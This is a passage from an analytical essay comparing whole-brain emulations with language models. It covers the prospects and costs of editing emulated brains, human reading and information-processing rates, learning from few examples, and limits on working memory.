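Sotala's 2012 survey is the main statement of this view. He asks whether digital minds (both emulations and purpose-built AI) could become better than humanity at achieving goals. He sorts their advantages into hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and lists human handicaps they might escape. Because he compares digital minds with living people, he does not directly address whether an edited emulation could compete with AI. But he says AI might improve itself more easily, because its designers can make it easy to understand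 and it may even read its own design documents. A summary published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, presents the advantages simply as those of AI over people.

### What engineers might change

The most cautious changes would imitate what already works on living brains. Shulman and Sotala both suggest altering the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. To imitate a drug that blocks one kind of receptor, engineers would change the numbers that represent that receptor. They could presumably limit the change to one brain region and undo it by reloading a snapshot, which a doctor cannot do with a pill. They could also try things that no drug does. Nick Bostrom suggests adding neurons to a particular area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable, in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints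 in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The drug-like changes would work only if the emulation included the relevant chemistry, and current brain models leave much of it out.

Engineers might also edit an emulation's brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. For some work this would be better than restarting from a snapshot, because the emulation would keep its memories of the day. An emulated mathematician halfway through a proof could continue without losing the afternoon's ideas, provided that engineers could separate relieving tiredness from the other things sleep does for the brain.

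Changing motivation risks wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Sotala's example is an emulation that relieves its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive, and afterwards may not want to be cured. An employer might see a less dramatic version in a worker that finds every task absorbing and never notices that one has become pointless.

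A more ambitious change would add a mental module, a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. People see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light because the visual cortex automatically corrects for the lighting. Sotala borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the idea of a "codic cortex" that would process computer code just as automatically. A programmer with one could see at a glance that two differently written programs compute the same sequence of numbers. Bostrom expects similar support for engineering or business strategy to give a mind a big advantage over people, who have to use general-purpose thinking there.

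Spare hardware is another possible resource, though Amdahl's law limits how much speed it can buy. If n processors can share a fraction f of a program's work, the program runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as it would on one. With f = 0.9 and a thousand processors, that is only about ten times. Hence Sotala's suggestion that extra processors might serve as something like extra working memory instead. He points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species.

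*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so differences in brain size are associated with about 16% of the variation in cognitive ability. People with large brains also grew up with them, and decades of experience connected the extra neurons to the rest of the brain. Neurons added to an adult emulation would lack that history.

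Sotala also imagines emulations sharing skills as modules, so that one that had mastered tax law could pass the skill to the others. Bostrom thinks this would be impossible among first-generation emulations, because minds can swap skills as files only if they store them in a standard format. Each brain stores what it knows in its own pattern of connections. An owner who wants a thousand tax lawyers can train one emulation and copy it, so skill modules would be useful mainly for combining what different emulations had learned.

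### Trial and error on copies

Engineers could search for useful edits without understanding the brain very well. Shulman would test alterations, like teaching methods, on thousands or even millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Sotala adopts this idea.

This requires cheap copies. Suppose each of 1,000 altered copies needs 40 subjective hours of testing. At $8,000 a subjective hour, the lower of the two costs based on Binder's hardware estimate, one round costs $320 million. At $2 an hour, with one chip per emulation, it costs $80,000. Alterations may also interact, as drugs do. Testing all 499,500 possible pairs would cost about $160 billion at $8,000 an hour and $40 million at $2.

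Good tests take time as well as money. Engineers can find out within an hour whether an altered copy solves more puzzles, but not whether it will gradually become paranoid or stop learning. Sotala accepts that some alterations could cause unforeseen long-term problems, and would test each copy intensively over an extended period. A problem that takes ten subjective years to appear would take two calendar years to find in a copy running at five times human speed, but less than four days at the thousandfold speed that Hanson considers typical.

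Owners might not wait even that long. Shulman warns that the competition he expects among emulations could force owners to adopt an alteration that raises productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values.

Shulman expects most such alterations to leave an emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. A thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives some idea of how much suffering this might involve. A company called OpenMind bases an emulation, Emma, on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, averaging many of her initial settings across them. At first her processing is largely incoherent. After the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she still cannot do much useful work, and her mental processes resemble dreaming or psychosis. By then, she is similar enough to a human brain that it is hard to be confident she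 is not conscious.

OpenMind is trying to get an emulation to work at all, whereas engineers improving a working one would start from a sane mind and could delete an obvious failure within minutes. But they could find delayed harms only by letting altered copies live with them. Following 1,000 copies for a subjective year would create 1,000 years of experience, much of which might be wretched. The person they scanned may have agreed to this in advance, but an altered copy might not feel bound by the agreement.

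### How modifiable a brain is

Sotala acknowledges that most of the gains in his survey depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. He raises the possibility that general intelligence is a collection of separate tricks, with no compact theory to explain it the way relativity explains gravity. Improving such a mind could be slow and difficult.

Hanson assumes a limited set of tweaks, with about 1,000 available by the time wages fall close to the cost of hardware. He expects these tweaks to adjust ems rather than redesign them. Engineers might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or reduce an em's interest in art, sex or parenting, but its main human capacities would survive.

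Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, defended this assumption by comparing the brain to decades-old financial software. He argued that if we had dozens of such programs only as object code, the machine instructions without the human-readable source code, it would be very hard to extract a generic financial system from them. Smigrodzki replied that the brain is modular and organises itself, and that a small number of principles produce all its detail from generic hardware and experience. As evidence of modularity, he noted that a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one example did not show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knew how many other details the brain needed besides its principles.

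Even if Smigrodzki is right about how brains develop, he may be too hopeful about editing an adult one. Artificial neural networks also learn through fairly simple rules, yet their developers find it hard to improve a trained network by altering individual connections. They usually train it further instead, and the equivalent for an emulation would be ordinary study. And if a few principles were enough to grow a mind, AI developers could use them without copying a brain.

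Binder worries that brains are sensitive to the kind of change engineers would make. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical differences affect how they feel and learn. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. Making someone much cleverer would be a far larger intervention than any of these, and Binder thinks its effects would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose architecture its developers control.

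These examples also give some support to the view that the limits can be edited out. If such small differences affect how people think, it would be surprising if they all made people worse at every job. Some drugs help with particular tasks, at least for a while.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest judging whether an improvement is plausible by asking why, if it would be so beneficial, people have not already evolved it. Sometimes there is a convincing answer. The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neither constraint applies to an emulation, so a larger or more active brain might well be an improvement, although its owner would have to pay for the extra hardware. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that reduce sleep,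 because sleep has other functions besides saving energy.

In the 2021 version of their argument, Bostrom and colleagues say that our ancestors may have needed to keep watching for predators more than they needed to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. They suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for navigating by landmarks. An emulation in a virtual office would have little need for either. But the method they mention is genetic change before the brain develops. In an adult emulation, the areas that handle smell have already specialised, and repurposing them for algebra would be a different and probably harder task.

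The wide variation in people's abilities is evidence that better-than-average brains are possible. But an employer can take advantage of that variation without editing, by scanning the most able people. Editing becomes worthwhile when it makes an emulation more capable than the best person available, or combines strengths that no single person has. Human variation is much weaker evidence that engineers could do either.

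### Competing with AI that developers can retrain

Suppose some edits do work, and each doubles an emulation's output. On the single-chip assumption, an emulation's memo costs seven to two hundred times as much as a language model's, so closing the gap would take three to eight edits. At $40,000 an hour, the gap is about a million to one, and closing it would take twenty edits. If AI developers halved the cost of a language model's memo every year, emulation researchers would have to find a new doubling every year just to keep the gap from widening.

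AI developers can also change more at once. They can replace the learning algorithm or the whole design of the network and train a new model from scratch, while emulation researchers have to leave most of the brain alone because they do not know which parts depend on which. Sotala cites an example from ordinary software, a benchmark production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. That is probably an extreme case, but an emulation's engineers could not attempt anything like it without discarding the brain's own methods.

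*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* accepts that a true emulation could increase its own intelligence by modifying itself. But discoveries about how to edit brains might help AI first, just as partial progress towards an emulation might. Anyone who could design a codic cortex could presumably sell it as a separate program, without a simulated person. Each edit also weakens the claim that the emulation is still the person whose judgement the employer trusted.

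Emulated engineers might speed up the search by working on their own software. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* models this with three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations; h, the available hardware; and e, the number of effective researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e.

If e stays constant, s grows by the same amount each year. If e rises in proportion to s, so that e = ks, then s doubles every (ln 2)/(hk) years, and twice the hardware halves the doubling time. If e rises faster still, each doubling takes less time than the last. The post quotes Hanson as expecting that engineers would easily find several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains at first, but that further gains would quickly become hard to find. In that case e would level off and growth would return to a steady pace. Developers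 of AI that can do research get the same feedback, and if Binder is right that such AI will come first, they will have been using it for some time before anyone has an emulation to improve.

Many edits may be unnecessary, because an emulation can use the same AI tools as a living professional. An edit that doubled an emulation's speed on a single chip would cut the cost of its $6 memo to $3. If a language model instead drafts the memo for less than $1 and the unedited emulation spends half an hour checking it, the total is less than $2, and no one has to experiment on a mind. But if the emulation costs $40,000 an hour, the check alone would cost $20,000, and a living professional would do it for $100.

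Tools should do as well as an edit when the emulation can hand over a self-contained piece of work and check the answer faster than it could produce one. Arithmetic and finding every clause in a contract that uses a particular term are both like this. Tools help less when the emulation has to understand something for itself. A language model can list forty clauses that affect page 4, but the emulated lawyer must still read the list and keep enough of it in mind to judge whether the client should sign. A larger working memory would help, but the edit would be worth making only if the client wanted a human lawyer's judgement and would accept it from one whose brain no longer worked quite like a human's.

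## Reading and learning speed

Reading speed limits how much work an emulated lawyer can do in a day and how much the lawyer can learn over a career. Developers train language models on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. But people can learn from a handful of examples and keep learning at work, and an emulation might do the same if its makers reproduced the biology of learning accurately.

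### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human mental speed from almost a century of published measurements. They calculate throughput, the number of bits of information a person takes in or acts on per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find the throughput of a task, they count the different things the person could have done in the time, allow for some being more likely than others, and ignore variation that doesn't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

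Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one. The typist's throughput is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

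Typists depend on this predictability and slow down a lot when they copy random letters. Most people also type at well below ten bits a second. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or just over four bits a second by the same formula.

To test whether the fingers hold the brain back, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they have to move. Tommy Cherry, who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concludes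 that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

Ten bits a second is a round figure for a wide range of rates. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising an object, which takes half a second. They put reading at 28 to 45. Some of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds but about 13 measured by its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

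Other experiments cast doubt on the idea of one fixed rate. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that the processes that select what reaches conscious attention handle only 3 to 4 bits a second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people process more information when a tracking task gets harder, which suggests that they often work below their limit. Whether the right figure is 4 or 40 hardly matters for the economics of emulation, because the gap between a person's reading and a language model's training is much larger than this tenfold difference.

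### Does the figure cover mental work?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Counting them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

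Meister told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that fast unconscious processing was possible in principle, but that he knew of no case where it had demonstrably helped someone learn or respond much faster than expected. His paper with Zheng discusses kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to lines covering 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. Learning that range perfectly takes only about two bits. The example is a good argument that some kinds of unconscious learning require little information, but it doesn't adequately answer Sauerbrei's point about balance, because someone catching themselves on a stair is responding to a new situation, and nobody in this exchange has measured how many bits that takes.

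The dispute matters little for desk work. Sauerbrei called the case for conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight", and reading a contract or checking a set of accounts is a conscious task. If he is right about movement, an emulation controlling a robot might process far more than ten bits a second, but so does the human worker it would replace. For an emulation in a virtual office, the extra processing is mostly an expense, because its owner pays to simulate circuits that keep a body upright, which the work doesn't require.

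People may think faster than they can show, which would be encouraging for emulations. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from natural bodies doing fixed tasks, so they leave room for a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. How much faster remains an empirical question. Jiang doubts that the difference is orders of magnitude, because brains evolved to control bodies and their timing fits the speed of muscle. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, practised motor programs, the spinal cord and the cube's own mechanism handle most of the detail, and the solver makes only a few real choices per second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought. He was talking about living brains,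 but his comment would apply equally to an emulation that copies one faithfully.

These rates are per subjective second, so an emulation of the expert typist running at N = 5 would process 50 bits per clock second. Even at $8,000 per subjective hour, the lower of the two costs based on Binder's hardware estimate, each of the 7,200 words the typist produces in that hour would cost $1.11.

### How fast an emulation could read

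*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Non-fiction is slower because it uses longer words. By the typist's formula, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits a second, somewhat below Zheng and Meister's range for reading. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, and even the best readers do not exceed about 800 with print at the ideal size.

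An emulation might read faster than its original without any change to its brain. A living reader has to move their eyes along each line, but an emulation's operators could feed words one at a time to the centre of its simulated vision. Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate*, tried this on living people by flashing words rapidly on a screen. People reached nearly 1,200 words a minute when they only had to decode the words. The rate fell to 800 once there were more words than short-term memory could hold.

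Eight hundred words a minute, 3.4 times Brysbaert's average, is probably too optimistic for a day spent reading contracts. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's natural reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently. Listening needs no eye movements, so this similarity suggests that much of the limit on reading speed comes from understanding language. Flashing words faster would not help an emulated lawyer who has to stop and think about what a clause means.

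Language models set a very different standard. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for the Qwen3 models it released a year later. At three quarters of a word per token, the smaller corpus contains about 11 trillion words. At 238 words a minute, with no breaks for sleep or thought, reading it once would take

11.25 × 10^12 words ÷ 238 words/min ≈ 4.7 × 10^10 minutes,

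or some 90,000 years.

| Training corpus | One emulation at human speed | One at N = 5 | One at N = 1,000 | A million copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 90,000 years | 18,000 years | 90 years | 33 days |
| 36 trillion tokens | 216,000 years | 43,000 years | 216 years | 79 days |

Dividing the reading among a million copies, as in the last column, would make it look manageable but would not produce one emulation that has read everything. Each copy would have read about 11 million words, the equivalent of a hundred or so long books, and would know only what other copies wrote down for it about the rest. If a question depended on two facts from different shares, someone would have to think to bring those two copies together to answer it. A language model's training adjusts one set of connections on the whole corpus, so it can draw on a Danish patent and a Brazilian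 soil survey in one answer, though it will not remember either perfectly.

Binder estimates that the million copies would also need 20 billion chips, far more than exist. The work would take 790 million subjective hours however the owner divided it, and at $8,000 an hour it would cost $6.3 trillion. If each emulation needed only one chip, at $2 an hour, the cost would fall to $1.6 billion. Even then, the emulations would use about 25 times as many chip-hours as the approximately 31 million Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model on a corpus of that size.

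Few jobs require anything like the whole corpus. Much of it is repetitive or useless, and an accountant does not need to read soil surveys. Suppose the literature of a profession fills 500 books of 100,000 words each. An emulation could read them in 3,500 subjective hours, or less than two working years. At N = 5, without rest, that would take about a month of real time. For an emulation that practises in a stable field, slow reading causes some delay but is not much of a barrier.

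Human reading speed becomes a barrier when the relevant material is large and keeps growing. Biomedical journals publish more than a million papers a year. At 5,000 words each, a year's papers would take one reader 40 years of nonstop reading, so an emulation would need a speed-up of about 40 to keep pace. A drug-safety reviewer looking for a rare reaction might need a single paragraph that could be in any of those papers. Human reviewers manage by using software to search abstracts and by dividing up the work, and emulations could do the same. But an employer who already relies on software to decide which papers matter is closer to having it read them too.

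### What a person can learn in a lifetime

Reading a book is not the same as remembering it, and Zheng and Meister also calculate a ceiling on what anyone could retain. They imagine a person who absorbs 10 bits every second for a hundred years, never sleeps and forgets nothing:

10 bits/s × 3.2 × 10^9 s = 3.2 × 10^10 bits,

which is just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as learning at the pace of a champion card memoriser, but that champion managed 18 bits a second, which would give 7 gigabytes. At 45 bits a second, the top of their range for reading, it would be about 18. By the typist's formula, the 15-trillion-token corpus contains about 7 terabytes, which is still hundreds of times as much.

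The brain could probably store much more than it takes in. Zheng and Meister multiply its 10^14 connections by about 5 bits each and get an upper limit of roughly 50 terabytes, though they consider that a vast overestimate. If intake is the constraint, giving an emulation more storage would not increase its knowledge.

Bits are a crude measure of expertise, however. A chess master may learn far more than a novice from the same number of games. In most professions the slow part of training is practice with feedback. An American surgeon spends four years at medical school and usually at least five more in residency, much of it operating under supervision.

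Jiang argues that physical skills are hard to speed up or transfer because they consist of co-ordination among a brain, a body and an environment. Someone learning to ride a bicycle wobbles, feels the error and corrects it repeatedly until the whole system becomes stable. Copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would fail unless it happened to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying a whole emulation avoids this difficulty because the copy gets the same simulated body as the original. But somebody still has to train the original, and if it learns surgery at N = 5, its simulated patients must also bleed and heal five times as fast. A convincing simulator would cut nine years of training to less than two, but a trainee working with real patients or a living instructor would spend most of its subjective time waiting.

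Ageing also limits how much an em can read. Even if one of Hanson's ems read nonstop for 300 subjective years before it became too inflexible to compete, it would get through only about 38 billion words, a third of one per cent of the smaller corpus. A faster computer wouldn't raise that total, because the em would age faster too.

Some flexibility is lost much earlier. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) estimated, from an online grammar quiz taken by some 670,000 English speakers, that the ability to learn a language's grammar starts to decline at about age 17. Part of the decline may come from leaving school and having less time to study, which an emulation's owner could fix. If the cause is in the brain, a faithful emulation would have the same decline. Owners could save a snapshot from the emulation's youth and train it again whenever its profession changed, but ten more subjective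 years would cost about $700 million at $8,000 an hour, or $175,000 on the single-chip assumption. The lower cost is affordable if many copies share it. Spending $700 million would make sense only for an occupation with enormous demand, and it is hard to think of one where employers would pay that much when AI was available.

### Learning from few examples

The size of a language model's training corpus can also be evidence in the emulation's favour. If a model needs 11 trillion words to become competent and a person needs a tiny fraction of that, the person is in one sense a much better learner.

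The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition held since 2023, explores this gap. Its main track limits teams to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child might hear by age 13. That is less than 1/100,000 of the text used to train Llama 3. On the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, the first round's winning entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words.

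This suggests that a learner, even an artificial network, does not need trillions of words to pick up grammar. But entrants could train their models on the same text many times, while no child replays everything it hears, and in the second round the entries that used more computation generally did better. The winning models also have little knowledge. A 13-year-old can explain why a friend is offended or how to mend a puncture, and no BabyLM model can do anything comparable.

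Comparing word counts makes people look like more efficient learners than they are, though, because a child also sees, touches, gets answers to its questions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Zheng and Meister estimate that the genome could contribute at most 0.8 gigabytes, and if they are right about throughput, everything a child takes in by age 13 adds at most about half a gigabyte. On those figures, a child's richer experience cannot make up for the missing terabytes of text. The throughput figure, however, assumes that unconscious learning adds almost nothing. That assumption may be weakest for language, because infants pick up its sounds and rhythms long before they can do anything resembling one of Zheng and Meister's tasks.

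Even if people learn hundreds or thousands of times more efficiently than AI models, an employer choosing between an emulated accountant and an AI may not benefit. The AI already knows English, and its developer has paid for the training and spreads the cost over millions of customers. The employer should compare how quickly each can learn what it does not yet know, such as how the firm values its stock or why one supplier's invoices are always wrong in March.

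### AI that learns in use

Commercial language models generally do not learn from their work as people do. Their connection strengths stay fixed while customers use them, so solving a problem does not change the model. Developers have several ways around this, but none quite reproduces how a person learns over a year in a job.

The simplest way to teach a language model something new is to include the material in its prompt every time. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a New Guinean language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The materials came to roughly 250,000 tokens, which an average reader would need 13 hours to read once. Aycock and colleagues later found that in tests of this kind,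 most of the benefit came from the example sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar. So the model learned from examples, as people often do, but seems to have got much less from the grammar book than a good student would.

What a language model learns this way disappears when the conversation ends, so many AI products let the model write notes and search them later. An emulation's short-lived copies would also have to rely on notes, but the method suits a language model better because rereading is much cheaper for it. An emulation would take about 52 subjective hours to read a million tokens of notes, at a cost of $105 on a single chip. A language model would read them for less than the $10 to $30 that Binder allows for a million tokens of output, since developers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

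Notes work best for things someone can put into words. A secretary who has worked for the same director for five years knows when a short reply means he is angry, but might be unable to explain how. Developers can try to train such knowledge into a model by adjusting its connections using examples from the job. This can damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so they have to mix in older training material and test the result. So far, this training has also needed more examples than a new secretary would.

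Researchers have built experimental networks that change some of their own connections as they read. If methods like these become reliable and cheap, emulations will lose what is probably their best remaining advantage as learners. Even without them, developers can collect what thousands of copies of a network encountered at work and use it to train the next version, giving it more experience of the job than any one person could acquire. This doesn't help much with learning to work for a particular director who has only one secretary, because the other copies have no experience of that director.

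### The rules an emulation would need

An emulation could use its human talent for learning only if its makers had worked out the update rules, the biological rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons. A brain scan shows those connections as they were when the person died, but not the rules for changing them.

Most existing brain models calculate how signals pass between neurons but keep the strength of each connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might recognise a face and begin a sensible sentence, but it could not form lasting memories. The nearest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who had surgery for epilepsy in 1953 and afterwards forgot new people and conversations within minutes. He still got better with practice at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, which an emulation with entirely fixed connections could not do. The emulation might also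 lose track of a conversation much sooner than he did, because it would lack the changes in connection strength that occur within a fraction of a second in a living brain.

This problem affects emulations that are copied and reset as well as those with long careers. Someone who spends an hour drafting a letter must still remember at the end what the client wanted. The short-lived workers that Shulman and Hanson describe therefore need at least the faster update rules, even though their owners plan to discard everything they learn.

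Slower learning is harder to reproduce because it involves more of the cell. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, Cook (2026) writes that the long-lasting strengthening of connections requires cells to switch on genes and make new proteins. In one set of experiments, mice needed the protein CAMTA1 to keep a memory for days and two others, TCF4 and ASH1L, to keep it for weeks. An emulation without some equivalent of the last two might do well in a week of tests and start work, but forget its training by the following month.

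Scientists cannot watch these changes throughout a whole brain. They have to preserve a piece of tissue before they can map all its connections, so they see each connection at only one moment. They can follow living neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in the brain of someone at work. Emulation researchers would have to combine many such experiments, then check the rules they inferred by testing whether an emulation still learned normally after several subjective years.

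Cook speculates that neurons store long-term memories through patterns of gene activity in the nucleus, rather than in the strength of connections among neurons, as most neuroscientists believe. Cook collects evidence that doesn't fit the standard view well. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the tiny spines that mark connections are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant connections are dismantled during metamorphosis.

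This is a minority view, and defenders of the standard view can reply that a network may preserve a memory while its individual parts change. But if Cook is partly right, a perfect wiring diagram would miss some of what the person knew. The owner of an emulated expert would then get the expert's temperament but only an unknown share of the expertise they paid for.

Approximate rules might be good enough for some work. An emulation that learned normally for a week before becoming confused would be useless as a trainee, but its owner could restart it every week and use it for the narrow range of jobs that need only what the original person already knew. Like a language model, it would have a fixed stock of knowledge, but it would read more slowly and know about far fewer subjects. Its knowledge would also go out of date while its owner waited for better neuroscience.

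### Which jobs reward which kind of learning

Suppose the neuroscience does work out, so that an emulation learns from as few examples as a person does. Whether this makes up for knowing less depends on how much examples cost. If an emulation needs k_e examples to master a task and an AI needs k_a, and each example costs c, the emulation saves its employer

(k_a − k_e) × c.

It is worth hiring if this comes to more than the extra cost of running it and the work is otherwise equally good.

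Needing fewer examples is a negligible advantage when examples are plentiful. A firm that wants its contracts summarised in a particular style has thousands of old summaries in its files, so it doesn't matter that a person would need only five. The same is true of translation between major languages and most programming. These jobs also favour broad knowledge, because the next document may be about any subject.

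Examples are expensive in an unfamiliar field where each one requires an experiment. Suppose a laboratory is developing a new kind of battery and each test costs $10,000. If a good chemist would find a workable recipe after 20 tests and an AI would need 50, the chemist's judgement saves $300,000. That would pay for 1,500 hours of a living chemist at $200 an hour, but only 37 hours of an emulated chemist at $8,000 an hour. If the emulation could run on a single cheap chip, the same money would pay for 150,000 hours. The laboratory would therefore hire the living chemist unless emulation hardware were cheap, in which case it might well choose the emulation.

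The figures of 20 and 50 are invented, and so far there is little reason to be confident about which would be larger. An AI that has read every published battery paper may need fewer tests than the chemist, because it can rule out recipes that failed in other laboratories. Broad knowledge can substitute for quick learning when a new problem resembles an old one. People should have the greatest advantage where little relevant material has been written and each case requires learning something new, such as calming a particular family during a dispute or working out why one old machine keeps jamming.

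Researchers could use living people to compare how well emulations and AI systems learn from examples, since a faithful emulation would learn about as well as the person it came from. They could give skilled workers and AI systems the same unpublished material from real jobs, gradually increase the number of examples, and record how the quality of the work changes. The comparison would need to run for months, since a person's advantage may come less from the first ten examples than from remembering the first hundred. Researchers would also have to repeat it with each new generation of AI, because any advantage people had in 2026 might disappear before anyone could scan a human brain.

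## Working memory and the single train of thought

Working memory keeps information available while someone is using it, such as the running total in mental arithmetic. It holds very little compared with what a person knows, so an emulated lawyer could think about only a few clauses of a contract at once, however widely they had read. People also seem able to follow only one deliberate line of thought at a time. A language model can take in the whole contract at once, though it doesn't always make good use of it.

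### Seven items or four

The oldest test of working memory is digit span. An experimenter reads out digits at about one a second, the listener repeats them in order, and the list grows until the listener fails. Most adults manage about seven digits. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, noticed similar numbers in different experiments. In one, listeners had to identify tones by number. They never confused two or three tones, made frequent mistakes with five or more, and could reliably tell apart only about six. Miller suspected that the match was a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and gave more attention to how people stretch the limit by grouping items.

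Seven items is probably too high an estimate of working memory's capacity, because people tested with spoken digits silently repeat and group them as they listen. When experimenters prevent both, adults hold three to five items, according to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001). In a typical experiment, several coloured squares appear on a screen for a tenth of a second. The screen goes blank briefly, then one square reappears, and the viewer says whether its colour has changed.

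Suppose the screen showed S squares and the viewer remembers K of them. The viewer answers correctly if the tested square is one of the K, and otherwise guesses. Let H be the proportion of changed squares that the viewer reports as changed, and F the proportion of unchanged squares that the viewer wrongly reports as changed. Guessing adds the same amount to both, so

K = S × (H − F).

A viewer who saw eight squares, noticed 70% of the changes and gave false alarms 20% of the time would have a K of 4.

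Cowan counts chunks, which are groups of items already closely linked in long-term memory. The letters F, B, I, C, B, S, I, B, M, I, R, S are too many to remember separately, but an American who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four chunks to remember. Experts constantly group items this way. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that after seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a chess master could put back far more of the pieces than a beginner could. The master lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

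An emulated expert would keep the chunks that the original person had built up, and so would every copy. An employer could also have one emulation study the firm's standard contract for a month, until it remembered whole sections as single chunks, and then copy that emulation. The month's 160 working hours would cost $320 on a single $2-an-hour chip, or about $1.3 million at $8,000 an hour.

However, chunking loses detail. Someone who remembers "dairy" instead of milk and cheese may buy yoghurt, and a lawyer who remembers clause 90 as "the liability cap" may forget that it excludes data breaches.

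### Memory exercises

Practice can greatly raise a person's score on a memory test without improving their working memory in general. In a 1980 study by K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised recalling strings of digits for about 230 hours and raised his span from seven digits to almost 80. He was a keen runner and learned to treat groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell to about six.

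Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reached the same conclusion in 2016, when they combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with control groups who had practised something else. An emulation's owner would therefore probably gain little from setting it memory exercises, however little its time cost. Having it study the subject it was going to work on would be a better use of the hours.

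### Whether software could raise the limit

Psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about what causes the limit on working memory, and the answer affects what an emulation's engineers could do about it. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016), Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues tested the three main explanations against the same experimental findings.

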